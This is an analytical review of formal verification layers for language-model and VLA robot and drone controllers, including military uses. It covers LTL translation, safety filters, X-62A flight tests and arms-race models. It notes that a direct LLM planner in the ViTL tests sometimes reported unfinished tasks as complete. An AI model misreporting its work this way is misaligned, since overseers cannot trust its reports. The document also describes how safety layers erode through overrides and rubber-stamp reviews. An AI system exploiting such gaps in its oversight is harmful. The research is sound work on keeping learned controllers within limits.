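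A person then gives an order, for example to fetch an umbrella, take it to a backpack and go on to a microwave oven. A language model replaces the names of objects with identifiers from the map, then writes a short Python program that produces a temporal logic formula when run. The program uses a small library of functions such as `ltl_and` and `ltl_until`. Rabiei and colleagues had the model write Python instead of the formula itself because language models are trained on a great deal of Python and very little temporal logic, in which they sometimes leave out a bracket or a term. If the program fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries again.

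The first two stops of that order give the formula EVENTUALLY (umbrella AND EVENTUALLY backpack). A program called Spot converts this into an automaton with three states: nothing done yet, umbrella reached, and finished. The planner then searches over pairs (x, q), where x is a position on the grid and q is a state of the automaton. It may step from (x, q) to (x′, q′) if three things hold:

- x′ is a neighbouring cell.
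- The move keeps a safe distance from obstacles.
- The automaton passes from q to q′ when it reads the labels at x.

A standard route-finding algorithm, A*, looks for the most efficient series of steps that ends in the "finished" state. A route that misses the umbrella never reaches that state, so a single search finds the route and ensures that it satisfies the formula. An ordinary controller then drives the robot along the route.

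This method, like several of the systems in this section, handles only orders that a robot can finish in a limited number of steps. The order to hold position at Line Bravo may require the vehicle to stay indefinitely, and the enemy partly determines when it can stop. Such orders call for the game-based methods that Tumova and colleagues describe, which look for behaviour that satisfies the formula whatever the other side does. Most of the evidence below therefore concerns tasks that can be completed and has little bearing on guarding a position.

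LTLCodeGen correctly translated at least 99 percent of the human-written robot commands in three existing collections. An earlier translator by some of the same researchers, in which the language model writes the formula directly, correctly translated between 95 and 99 percent. Rabiei and colleagues then compared their whole system with a language model that plans directly, using 150 game maps with objectives to reach in order. GPT-4o reached the objectives on 8 percent of the maps when it planned the moves itself, and on 79 percent when it only translated and the route planner chose the moves.

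Much of that difference probably reflects how poorly a 2024 language model navigates a grid, which any route planner would have corrected. Some of the remaining failures came from the formula, which required the robot to visit the objectives in sequence. On certain maps, the robot could reach the first objective only by passing through a later one. No path satisfied the formula, so the planner returned no route, whereas a person would have passed through the later objective and come back to it afterward.

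The researchers also gave a real robot 45 orders of increasing difficulty. The hardest left the destination to be inferred, as in a remark about having no date on Valentine's Day and wanting to watch a romantic comedy. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Kind of order | Number | LTLCodeGen with GPT-4o | Direct formula with GPT-4o | LTLCodeGen with GPT-4o-mini | Direct formula with GPT-4o-mini |
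|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 10 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Several objects, with some to avoid or a condition | 10 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Visits in a set order or repeated visits | 15 | 100 | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| Ambiguous | 10 | 70 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

LTLCodeGen never produced an invalid formula, but with the smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, it produced more valid formulas with the wrong meaning on the 15 orders that involved sequences or repeated visits. When GPT-4o-mini wrote formulas directly, two were correct, nine were invalid and four were valid but wrong. With LTLCodeGen, four were correct and the other 11 were valid but wrong. Software can detect an invalid formula, which stops the mission, but it can't detect that a valid formula has the wrong meaning, so the planner will carry it out.

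### Two ways to catch a wrong formula

One remedy is to translate the same order many times. In *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a language model explains and rewords each command in 20 ways, and a second model writes ten formulas for each version. Many of the 200 formulas look different but mean the same thing, such as NOT EVENTUALLY p and ALWAYS NOT p. The program Spot groups the logically equivalent formulas, and the system adopts the largest group. This vote raised accuracy from 88 to 98 percent on drone commands and from 87 to 95 percent on robot arm commands.

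Voting works best when the translator's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. If the 200 attempts were independent, a translator that is right 88 percent of the time would almost never produce a wrong majority. SELP's vote was still wrong on 2 percent of drone commands, presumably because some wordings repeatedly lead the model to the same misreading. An engineer could have the system ask the commander when the vote is close, but that would not catch a wrong translation that wins by a wide margin.

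Wu and colleagues also tested whether the formula improves the plan. In SELP, another language model generates the plan one step at a time, and the automaton blocks any step that would make the order impossible to complete. The drone tasks involved visiting rooms in a building under one to five constraints, such as entering the orange room before the black one. SELP's plans followed the whole order in 95 percent of tasks, compared with 38 percent for GPT-4 planning alone. SELP's lead over other planners grew with the number of constraints.

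That comparison overstates the formula's benefit, because SELP's planner had also trained on about 37,000 example plans. The same study also measured the effects of the training and the veto separately. Llama 2, the small model underlying the planner, followed 5 percent of the orders with neither, 78 percent with only the veto, 81 percent with only the training, and 95 percent with both.

The veto made the average flight 7.6 percent longer. That average covers only plans that obeyed the order, so part of the increase may come from harder tasks that the planner would have failed without the veto. Few commanders would prefer a slightly quicker flight that ignores a constraint, so in this experiment checking the plans was a net benefit, as defenders of checkable orders predict.

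Zuzuárregui and Carpin instead look for disagreements between a plan and a specification written separately. One copy of Anthropic's Claude writes the mission plan, and another, which doesn't see the plan, writes the LTL formula. At first, the two copies compare only the number of tasks each has found, because sharing more tended to make one repeat the other's interpretation.

Spot then generates sample sequences of events that the formula allows, and an arbiter judges whether they match the original order. The arbiter can be a person, but in the experiments it was OpenAI's GPT-5. If the arbiter finds a mismatch, the second model rewrites the formula. Once the arbiter approves, SPIN, a long-established program for checking software designs, searches every possible run of the plan for one that breaks the formula. If SPIN finds one, the first model receives the error and writes a new plan.

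The system produced a correct, verified mission in 63 of 70 trials. It detected 16 conflicts during the trials and resolved 10 of them without help. One order was for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading per tree, two per tree, or two taken between the trees. The arbiter rejected the model's first interpretation, and the model corrected it.

A mission goes to the robot only after it has passed every check, so an unresolved conflict leaves the robot parked. That is usually the better failure on a farm, but it may not be when a soldier is waiting for ammunition. The checks are also not fully independent, because both writers are copies of the same model and can misread an order in the same way. The arbiter is then the only safeguard against the error.

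### Replanning when new objects appear

Advocates of end-to-end models object that a plan made in advance will fail when the scene changes. Liang and colleagues partly answer this with ViTL, in which the robot starts without a map and changes its plan as it discovers things. Their example is an order to clean either the chair or the couch and then turn on the television. They simplify both cleaning an object and turning it on to reaching it, so the formula is EVENTUALLY ((chair OR couch) AND EVENTUALLY tv).

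Each step through the automaton has a weight. An object that the robot hasn't found has a weight of 1, one that it has seen has a much lower weight, and one that it has tried and failed to reach has a much higher weight. The planner follows the route to completion with the lowest total weight and recalculates after every discovery or failure. A robot ordered to reach either a chair or a couch heads for the couch if it sees one while searching for a chair. A drone with orders to inspect either a bridge or a ford could switch between them in the same way, without another call to the language model that wrote the formula.

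For comparison, Liang and colleagues had the same language model, GPT-5.2, plan directly. After each discovery, it received the order again and chose the next object. The direct planner completed 88.3 percent of 2,000 generated commands, and ViTL completed 95.3 percent. All of ViTL's failures were mistranslations. The direct planner sometimes broke a constraint immediately, for instance by going first to a television it was ordered not to reach before the bed, and sometimes reported an unfinished task as complete. In 50 simulated runs that both systems completed, ViTL's paths were 15 percent shorter.

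ViTL's lead of 7 points is much smaller than the 71 points in the game-map test and the 58 points between SELP and GPT-4. The tasks differ, and choosing the next object is easier than planning every move, but the lead is probably also smaller because language models have improved. GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models. A formal layer may therefore improve results less as language models get better at following complicated orders, but being able to check a plan before launch will be useful either way.

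ViTL's high score also excludes navigation, the hardest part of the job, because the 2,000-command test replaced it with random draws. In realistic simulated buildings, the robot found a single object only 54 percent of the time, so an order with three objects would succeed in roughly 15 percent of attempts, even with perfect planning. ViTL's constraints apply only to objects at which the robot deliberately stops, so it can drive past something it has orders not to reach. A military no-go zone would need a predicate that the software checks at every position along the path.

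### Grounding in everyday language

Most of these tests gave the translator a short, tidy vocabulary. VLTL-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by English and colleagues, tests what happens when a system has to do its own grounding. It covers a warehouse, a set of traffic lights and a search-and-rescue mission, each with a fixed list of actions and objects. The researchers took 43 sentence patterns with known formulas, filled them with random actions and objects in varied wording, and had GPT-4o remove sentences that made no sense, which left more than 7,000 examples for each setting. Every example includes one record of events that satisfies the formula and one that violates it, so testers can check what a translated formula would allow.

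The warehouse is the hardest setting because its sentences rarely use the official names. For example, "long chair" means a bench, and "glass for alcoholic beverage" means a wine glass. As the first section described, grounding cut the best system's accuracy from 100 percent to between 46 and 60 percent. Two other translators reached 26 to 38 percent.

Even those figures may be too high. They almost exactly match the share of formulas that gave the right result on both records of events, and a wrong formula can pass that test by luck. When English and colleagues counted the warehouse sentences in which every phrase was grounded correctly, the best score was 13 percent. One wrong phrase makes the whole sentence wrong, so a model that grounds a third of phrases correctly will get only about one in nine two-phrase sentences right.

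The language models in that benchmark were small and dated from 2025 or earlier, and English and colleagues later closed most of the gap with a specialised classifier, GinSign. To simulate a growing vocabulary, they hid some predicates from GinSign during training and listed them only at test time. It still matched 83 to 93 percent of phrases to the right predicate, compared with 100 percent for predicates it had trained on. A unit could therefore add a word without retraining the classifier, but should expect more mistakes with that word. GinSign also cannot yet ground numbers or time limits, which an order such as "report within thirty seconds" requires.

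Technical requirements are harder to translate than simple commands. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested translators on requirements with nested conditions, and its own system scored highest, with only 28 percent correct. GPT-4o, given examples, got 15 percent. It failed mostly because it used names that did not match the supplied vocabulary or invented new ones. Lang2LTL, a translator for robot navigation commands, scored 2 percent. Current models would probably do much better, judging by the 73 to 97 percent that Schön and colleagues measured on robot commands and nested sentences. Even so, a commander should not assume that a translator with 99 percent accuracy on commands like "go to the umbrella, then the backpack" can accurately translate a page of rules of engagement.

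### Misperceived predicates and misread orders

A correct proof does not help when a detector supplies the wrong label, as with the farmer's truck in the first section. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The software keeps a set of likely descriptions of the scene and looks for a plan that works for all of them. If the camera can't show whether a bridge is intact, the plan might use a ford, which works either way.

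This approach can work with an imperfect vision model. Roughly, the model must favour the right answer over the wrong one by some minimum margin in every observation, so that repeated observations of an unchanging scene reduce the error. An enemy's decoys can violate this condition, because a good inflatable tank looks like a tank in every picture.

The formula may also encode the wrong intent. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes translation as a critical bottleneck because the planner will carry out whatever task the formula describes.

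Defenders reply that if a drone abandons its post, investigators can at least use the log to trace either kind of error. If the label "crossed" became true when the video shows no threat, the detector failed. If the labels were right and the formula allowed the drone to leave, the fault lies in the translation or in the order itself. With an end-to-end model, investigators would have the images, the order and a list of movements, with no readable step in between. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* makes a similar point about checking before launch, when a person can inspect the translation and the list of objects its words refer to.

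This reply is stronger for intent than for perception. People can review a formula before the vehicle moves, but a detector may mislabel an object only moments before the vehicle acts on that label, and finding the faulty detector afterwards does not undo a strike. Review also works only if the reviewer notices the mistake. Zuzuárregui and Carpin's arbiter was a language model, so their trials don't show how well a tired officer would catch mistakes.

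One farmer in Zuzuárregui and Carpin's study asked for a 300-foot row of beans in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The robot would have had to drive out of the field to complete the mission, and the language models had the field's dimensions. The mission still passed verification in all five trials because the formula matched the farmer's mistaken order. Zuzuárregui and Carpin concluded that software should also verify limits that apply to every mission, whatever the user asks for.

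## The view that both will be combined, with formal limits around a learned controller

The bean-planting robot needed a limit that applied regardless of its orders. Scout AI already sets such limits on its armed drones, using deterministic components outside the model. Supporters of a combined design would build the whole system this way, with a learned model that sees, searches and steers, and a small formal layer that restricts what it may do. Engineers would then have to list only what the vehicle must never do, which is far less than everything it might encounter.

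The design also eases the testing problem that retraining creates, because a proof about the limits doesn't depend on what the network proposes, so it holds for every version. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the usual mathematical tool for such limits as fast and minimally invasive, and cites earlier work that added it to VLAs without changing the model.

### Above the model and below it

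A formal layer above the model gives it one subtask at a time. For the Line Bravo order, the layer would store the formula and instruct the model to hover at a given spot. When "crossed" or "new_task" became true, the layer would send a different instruction. The model would never have to interpret the word "unless", although the layer would still need a detector for the crossing. The layer should also hold limits on the whole mission, such as a finishing time.

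A formal layer below the model is a safety filter, which passes, alters or replaces each action the model proposes before it reaches the motors. The filter needs a prediction of how the vehicle moves and, for each limit, a number h that is positive inside the limit and negative outside, but it doesn't need the order. For a ceiling of 120 metres, h is 120 minus the altitude in metres. For a deadline to return home, h is the time remaining minus the time the flight home would take.

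Blocking only those actions that would make h negative at once would be too late for a moving vehicle. A drone flying at 20 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs v²/2a = 40 metres to stop. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, solve this with a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. Their filter, Guardrails, keeps predicting what would happen if the vehicle began that manoeuvre now:

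```
at every control step:
    proposed = action from the learned model
    escape   = first action of the backup manoeuvre
    path     = predicted path if the backup manoeuvre began now
    margin   = min(lowest h along path, h_safe at the end of path)
    w        = 0 if margin is ample, rising to 1 as margin falls to 0
    send (1 - w) * proposed + w * escape
```

Here h_safe is positive if the path ends in a condition that the vehicle can maintain indefinitely without breaking a limit. A vehicle that starts with a positive h_safe therefore always has a path to such a condition, provided it moves as predicted.

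Guardrails draws on the theory of control barrier functions, as do most filters for VLAs. The more common version picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one and limits how fast the margin, h, may shrink. In discrete steps, the rule is h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now), with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.1, a drone 20 metres from a boundary may come at most 2 metres closer in the next step, and a drone 1 metre away at most 10 centimetres.

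### The safety chip: a veto on subtasks

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024), from a project at Brown University, applies formal limits to the steps of a plan. A person writes prohibitions in English, a language model translates each one into LTL, and an expert checks the translation, which is easier than writing the formula from scratch. The software then joins the formulas with AND and converts them into an automaton.

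The language model is then used a second time, with only the goal as input, to propose one step at a time. As in SELP, the automaton blocks any step that breaks the formula, but here the formula contains only the prohibitions, not the whole order. After each blocked step, the model receives an explanation and tries again. In one example, the model proposes that a robot in a kitchen walk to the bathroom. The automaton blocks this step because the robot must enter the living room first. It also blocks the living room, because the robot must enter the bedroom before that. The model then finds the permitted route.

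The researchers tried 20 household tasks in a simulator, with one to five constraints each. One set of constraints concerned only the order of visiting rooms, and the other also covered objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. GPT-4 ran all the agents. These are the results, in percent:

| Agent | Rooms: reached goal | Rooms: broke no constraint | Objects: reached goal | Objects: broke no constraint |
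|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints given | 90 | 38 | 94 | 30 |
| Constraints in English in the prompt | 100 | 56 | 100 | 56 |
| Safety chip, formulas unchecked | 76 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

Having experts reword the English constraints precisely made little difference (compliance was 54 and 62 percent), so vague wording was not the main reason the agent broke them. With checked formulas, the agent using the safety chip reached its goal slightly more often than the agent with no constraints, possibly because the explanations contained useful information. With unchecked formulas, success in the rooms test fell to 76 percent because the software was enforcing mistranslated prohibitions, and the agent still broke a real prohibition in 16 percent of runs.

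Yang and colleagues also gave a four-legged Spot robot two tasks with up to ten constraints. With the safety chip, the robot reached the goal in 98 percent of runs and never broke a constraint. With the constraints in the prompt instead, it reached the goal just as often but obeyed the constraints only 34 percent of the time, and with more than five constraints it never obeyed them all. An agent that wrote program code reached the goal 53 percent of the time and obeyed the constraints 55 percent of the time. In three further tests, the constraints contradicted the task. The safety chip stopped the robot, while the other two agents attempted the task anyway and broke the constraints.

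These results depend on conditions that would not exist on a battlefield. The simulator supplied the true state of every object, and the robot trial assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failure. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one would probably obey constraints in its prompt more often. The contradictory tasks are stronger evidence for a veto, because in those tasks the other agents put the goal ahead of the limits.

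### NL2SpaTiaL: scoring proposed paths

Vetoing steps such as "walk to the bathroom" is too coarse a check for a vision-language-action model (VLA), which outputs positions or movements. *NL2SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) translates English into rules about distances and directions, and each rule gives a path a score. For "stay inside the zone", the score is (R − δ) − (d + r), where R is the radius of the zone, δ the required clearance, d the vehicle's distance from the centre and r the vehicle's own radius. A rule marked ALWAYS gets its lowest score over time, and rules joined by AND get the lowest score among them. A positive result means the path satisfies the rules, and its size shows by how much.

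The experiments used robot arms, but the same arithmetic applies to a drone. Suppose a drone with a radius of 1 metre has to stay inside a zone with a radius of 500 metres, with 20 metres to spare. A path that reaches 430 metres from the centre scores 49, and one that reaches 490 metres scores −11.

In the demonstration, the VLA π0 generated several short paths at each step. The software discarded those that broke a rule and chose the highest-scoring path from the rest. Luo and colleagues report no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the method can run but not how many failures it prevents. They also used the scores to monitor another VLA, π0.5, and the signal rose and fell as the arm repeatedly tried and failed to grasp a bowl. A supervisor could use such a signal to stop a task that is not progressing.

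Choosing the path with the highest score can make a vehicle too cautious. If the rules contain only limits, that path is the one furthest from every boundary, and a drone that stays in the middle of its zone may find nothing. An engineer can add the goal to the rules, but then the software has to translate the order too, which introduces errors.

Those translation errors become much more common as rules get more deeply nested. Luo and colleagues had language models write each rule as a tree of nested clauses instead of a single line of symbols. After training on this format, the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3 correctly translated 98 percent of shallow rules, 90 percent of intermediate ones and 70 percent of the most deeply nested. With a single line, its accuracy on the deepest rules was 49 percent. GPT-5.2, which received five examples and no special training, correctly translated 42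 percent of the deepest rules as trees and 18 percent as single lines. A standing limit such as a zone boundary is usually a shallow rule that an expert can check once and reuse on every mission, whereas orders are often more complicated and each one is new.

### VLA-AN: correcting a drone's path

*VLA-AN* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone model, developed at Zhejiang University and the company Differential Robotics, whose output passes through a correction module. Both run on board the drone. The model outputs a target point, a heading and a signal for whether to plan again. The module then draws a path to the target and checks it against the image from a depth camera. If the path meets an obstacle, the module calculates a push away from the obstacle's surface, bends the path accordingly and adjusts the timing so that the drone can physically fly it.

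The researchers trained the model on more than 100,000 flight paths, many of them in photorealistic scenes that software had reconstructed from video. These are its success rates in simulation:

- 98.1 percent when flying to a described object
- 94.6 percent on instructions about spatial relations, such as stopping to the right of a chair
- 85.7 percent on long instructions with several stages
- 82 percent when following a moving target

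Success on real drones was comparable. Three other VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T N1.5) did worse on every kind of task and often flew unsafely in narrow corridors and among trees.

The correction module may not explain that lead, because the models also differed in their training and no experiment compared VLA-AN with and without the module. Training clearly mattered a great deal, since a version that skipped all three training stages reached the right object only 34 percent of the time. The module pushes the drone away from walls, which does not help it choose the right object. It also comes without a proof that its push will always be enough, so it is a weaker safeguard than a filter with a guarantee. VLA-AN does show that a drone VLA can achieve very high success rates with a geometric check below it.

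### The X-62A and its successors

The best military precedent is a crewed aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight-control software. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA let machine-learning agents fly it. The aircraft kept a safety system from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. When the aircraft nears one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the trips had kept every test flight in the "low risk" category, no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16.

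In September 2023 the agents fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) called these the first such tests in the air. Edwards Air Force Base reported changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. At that pace, testers could not have established each version's reliability by trial alone. They could fly new versions because the limits around the agents stayed the same.

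The trips worked partly because a pilot was there to take over, and an uncrewed vehicle has no pilot on board. Guardrails, which Singletary and colleagues tested on the same aircraft, is closer to what such a vehicle needs, because it blends in an automatic manoeuvre and leaves the controller partly in charge. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, it enforced limits on g-force, altitude and position, separately and in combination. All the limits held, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. However, the flights tested Guardrails only with a human pilot. Its guarantee does not depend on who sends the commands, but a learned agent might cope less well than a test pilot when the aircraft does not follow the agent's commands.

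After the dogfights, work began on a major upgrade of the X-62A's sensors and computers, as Kohler describes in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*. The aircraft has also been used to test missile evasion in a project called Have Remy, for which Lockheed Martin trained an agent within hours on billions of simulated missions. According to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), the project also tested software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in the air matches its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor could complement a filter, since it may show that an agent is outside familiar conditions before the aircraft nears any limit.

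In April 2026, an agent flying the X-62 VISTA used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. It made 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. The Air Force did not reveal the tests until August, D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, ran an outside developer's agent on the aircraft and tested safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within user-set limits. This is almost exactly the combined design, but Kohler's official account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no figures for how often the rules intervened or how much they reduced performance.

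A successor programme, VENOM, has modified more F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reported in July that piloted flights and autonomy tests had begun. All this work remains experimental. It is good evidence that fixed limits can contain a learned controller in a fast aircraft, but the dogfights and intercepts did not test whether an agent can interpret a commander's plain-language order.

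### Too much caution and no way out

A filter that intervenes early protects the vehicle but also restricts what it can do. The drone that needs 40 metres to stop can't fly at full speed towards a boundary 30 metres away. If its position may be wrong by 15 metres, the filter has to leave a 55-metre margin. In a narrow corridor between two forbidden zones, the drone may have to fly very slowly or stay out altogether. Singletary and colleagues similarly complain that conventional safety trips often sacrifice the task to protect the vehicle.

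Small corrections can also cause a task to fail. A filter may push the vehicle into positions that none of the model's training demonstrations covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains that the model's next actions then become unreliable. The filter keeps preventing violations while the model gets further from completing its task. The paper proposes collecting more varied demonstrations, which gives up some of the convenience of adding a filter to a finished model.

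The filter can also leave the vehicle stuck at an obstacle. The permitted action closest to "go forward" may be to stop just short of it, and the model may then keep proposing to go forward indefinitely. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the strict limit but adds a preference for safe actions that lead round the obstacle and back to the original path. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) instead filters a whole chunk of actions together. In its demonstration, a real robot arm went round a bottle and finished the task. Both methods add some planning to the filter, which makes the formal layer larger.

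The hardest case is a vehicle with no safe fallback. A quadcopter can usually hover, but not for long on a low battery, and a fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air. Stopping is a poor fallback for a ground robot under fire with a casualty on board. A commander might also declare a zone forbidden while a drone is already inside it, so that every available action breaks the limit for a while. Engineers have to decide in advance which limit the vehicle will break in such cases. Even a proof that the vehicle follows their decision doesn't show that the decision was right.

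### A remnant of the guarantee, or a brake on the model

Defenders of the full pipeline object that a filter preserves only a small part of their guarantee, because it cannot check whether the vehicle is obeying its order. Under the Line Bravo order, a filter could keep the drone near its post, cap its altitude and bring it home before the battery ran out. But if the model mistook another line inside the permitted zone for Line Bravo, the filter would allow all of its actions.

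Supporters of the combination can reply that the remaining formal limits guard against the most important errors, even when the translation is wrong. A simple limit at the edge of the field would have caught the farmer's mistake in the bean-planting mission. Position and altitude are also easier to measure than whether a truck is hostile, although jamming can corrupt position data and make a geofence unreliable. When commanders have time, they can put more of the order into the formal layer above the model. The safety chip and *NL2SpaTiaL* show that this is possible, but each addition needs its own translation, predicates and checks, so the design gradually becomes a pipeline again.

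Advocates of end-to-end models object that even a small formal layer slows the model and restricts it at the edge of its abilities, where a fight may be decided. Guardrails partly addresses this objection by leaving commands unchanged until the aircraft approaches a limit. The limits may also speed up development. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called the X-62A's safety trips key to faster testing, because the team can update its agents after a flight and fly them again within hours. This argument is convincing for a test range, where nobody gains from pushing the aircraft over a limit. In combat, an enemy who worked out where a drone's permitted zone ended could wait just outside it, and the drone could not follow until someone with the authority to move the boundary did so.

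## The view that competition will strip out the formal layer whatever its merits

A commander whose drones keep losing targets at the edge of their permitted zone can ask for a larger zone. If the larger zone leads to more successful attacks, the next request will be easier to justify. An enemy who fights without such limits adds to the pressure to loosen them. People who hold this view expect this to continue until little of the formal layer is left.

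This view is about incentives. The formal layer could improve results and still disappear, because the people who decide whether to keep it notice its delays and refusals on every mission but rarely notice the accidents it prevents. Erosion, the gradual weakening, bypassing or removal of the layer while the system stays in use, can happen through small changes that each have a sensible reason, without anyone deciding against formal methods.

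### How a formal layer weakens while it stays on paper

The Line Bravo order keeps a drone at its post until a threat crosses the line or a new task arrives. The written rules for that drone could stay the same, or look just as strict, through all of these changes:

- Engineers broaden a predicate. At first, "crossed" becomes true only when the detector is 95 percent confident that an armoured vehicle is past the line. After the drone misses an attack, they lower the threshold to 60 percent and include trucks. The planner still satisfies the formula on every path, but the drone now leaves its post when a farmer drives by.
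- The software starts to allow actions that it has failed to check. A solver, the program that looks for a safe plan or a violation, sometimes runs out of time. The vehicle can then either stop or go ahead, and a unit that has lost vehicles standing still under fire will prefer the second setting. Solvers tend to be slowest in crowded, complicated scenes, which is where checking matters most.
- Operators override the layer out of habit. The override is there for emergencies, but if most refusals turn out to be false alarms, operators learn to press the button without reading the reason.
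- Reviewers stop reading. An officer who has approved 200 correct formulas in a row has little reason to study the next one, especially with soldiers waiting.
- A trained network takes over more of the decision. Engineers replace several hand-built conditions with a single predicate, valid_target, which a network computes. The rule ALWAYS (fires IMPLIES valid_target) looks strict, but in practice the network's output determines when the drone may fire.

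Some of these changes may be justified, since a missed attack can do more harm than a false alarm. But an inspector who examined only the formula and its proof would find nothing wrong. To detect erosion, inspectors would need the detector thresholds, the share of checks that time out, the number of overrides per mission, the time officers spend on each review, and a list of the predicates that a network computes.

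### A race in which safety costs performance

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this kind of pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but they note that it also suits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A rival's success is therefore as good as the team's own when e is 0 and as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

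Suppose two armies, North and South, are developing drone software, and each has accurate information about the other. North's capability is 1.2, South's is 1.0, and their enmity is 0.5. Each army's safety level represents how much of the formal layer it keeps.

| Stage | North's safety | South's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster | Value to North | Value to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
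| Both keep the whole layer | 1 | 1 | North | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| South makes the first cut | 1 | 0.79 | South | 21% | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Neither gains from a further cut | 0.4 | just over 0.2 | North | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

South's first cut lifts its score just above North's, North responds with another cut, and the two continue downwards until North reaches 0.4. To overtake North from there, South would have to go below 0.2, and winning with less than a 20 percent chance of success is worth no more to South than letting North win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). North still wins, but both armies can now expect less than half of what full safety would have given them. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect, in which each side reduces its precautions a little at a time until neither has a reason to go further.

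In general, the leader's safety level settles at its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A narrower lead is therefore more dangerous. If North led by only 0.05, its safety level would fall to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to 90 percent.

Good intelligence about a rival can also raise the risk of disaster. For two completely hostile sides with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither side knows its own capability or its rival's. If both sides know both capabilities, the chance is 67 percent, because sides that discover they are close in capability cut their precautions drastically.

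The model fits drones imperfectly. In the model, a disaster ruins everyone, whereas a drone that attacks the wrong convoy mostly harms the people in it. An army has less reason to keep its precautions than the model assumes if those people are foreign civilians, and may have more if they are its own soldiers. The model also assumes a race that ends once, with a single winner. Armies that fight for years can see the results of removing a precaution and restore it, although they can also keep removing others.

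### What changes if checking improves results

The outcome depends on the minus sign in c − s, which means each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that teams may need some safety to be effective in the real world at all. Defenders of checkable orders make the same point when they argue that assurance can bring a net gain.

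A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Let the score be c − k × s, where k is the assurance cost per unit of safety. The original model sets k at 1. Repeating the comparison between North and South, the leader's safety now settles at its lead divided by k × e, again with a ceiling of 1:

| Assurance cost k | North's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
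| 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| −0.25 | 1 | 0% |

In the last row, checking adds to the score. With the whole layer in place, North scores 1.45 and South scores 1.25. South's score would drop to 1.0 if it removed its layer, and any victory would end in disaster, so neither army has a reason to cut its layer.

North can also tolerate a modest performance penalty here, but only because it has a clear lead. If the two sides were equal, any positive k, however small, would reduce safety to its minimum. An army facing an equal opponent therefore needs a formal layer that maintains or improves performance.

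The SELP drone tests suggest that k can be negative, since the formal veto greatly increased the share of orders that a small language model followed. But the formal layer's advantage was much smaller in the ViTL test, which used a newer model, so k may be negative now and become positive as models improve.

The parts of the layer also have different drawbacks, so an army may keep an automatic check that prevents failed missions but drop a slow human review. Armies act on the drawbacks they notice. SELP's veto made flights slightly longer, which a flight log would show, but the researchers could see the failures it prevented only by running the same tasks without it. An army that never runs such a comparison could remove a layer that was helping it.

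Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much to change how strongly a technology rewards risk-taking. Their best suggestion is to steer research towards approaches that reward it little, which in this version of the model means lowering k.

### Safer technology and bolder users

Even a layer that works well can lead people to take more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands better, or use the most powerful version it can build.

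In one of Stafford and colleagues' illustrations, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. If the most powerful version of the technology carries a risk of disaster above about 20 percent per attempt, the states can settle into a cautious pattern in which neither uses the technology while one is ahead, and both choose the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both use the most powerful version at every stage. An advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race, an effect they call risk compensation. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements do reduce the total risk. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would have used the dangerous version anyway.

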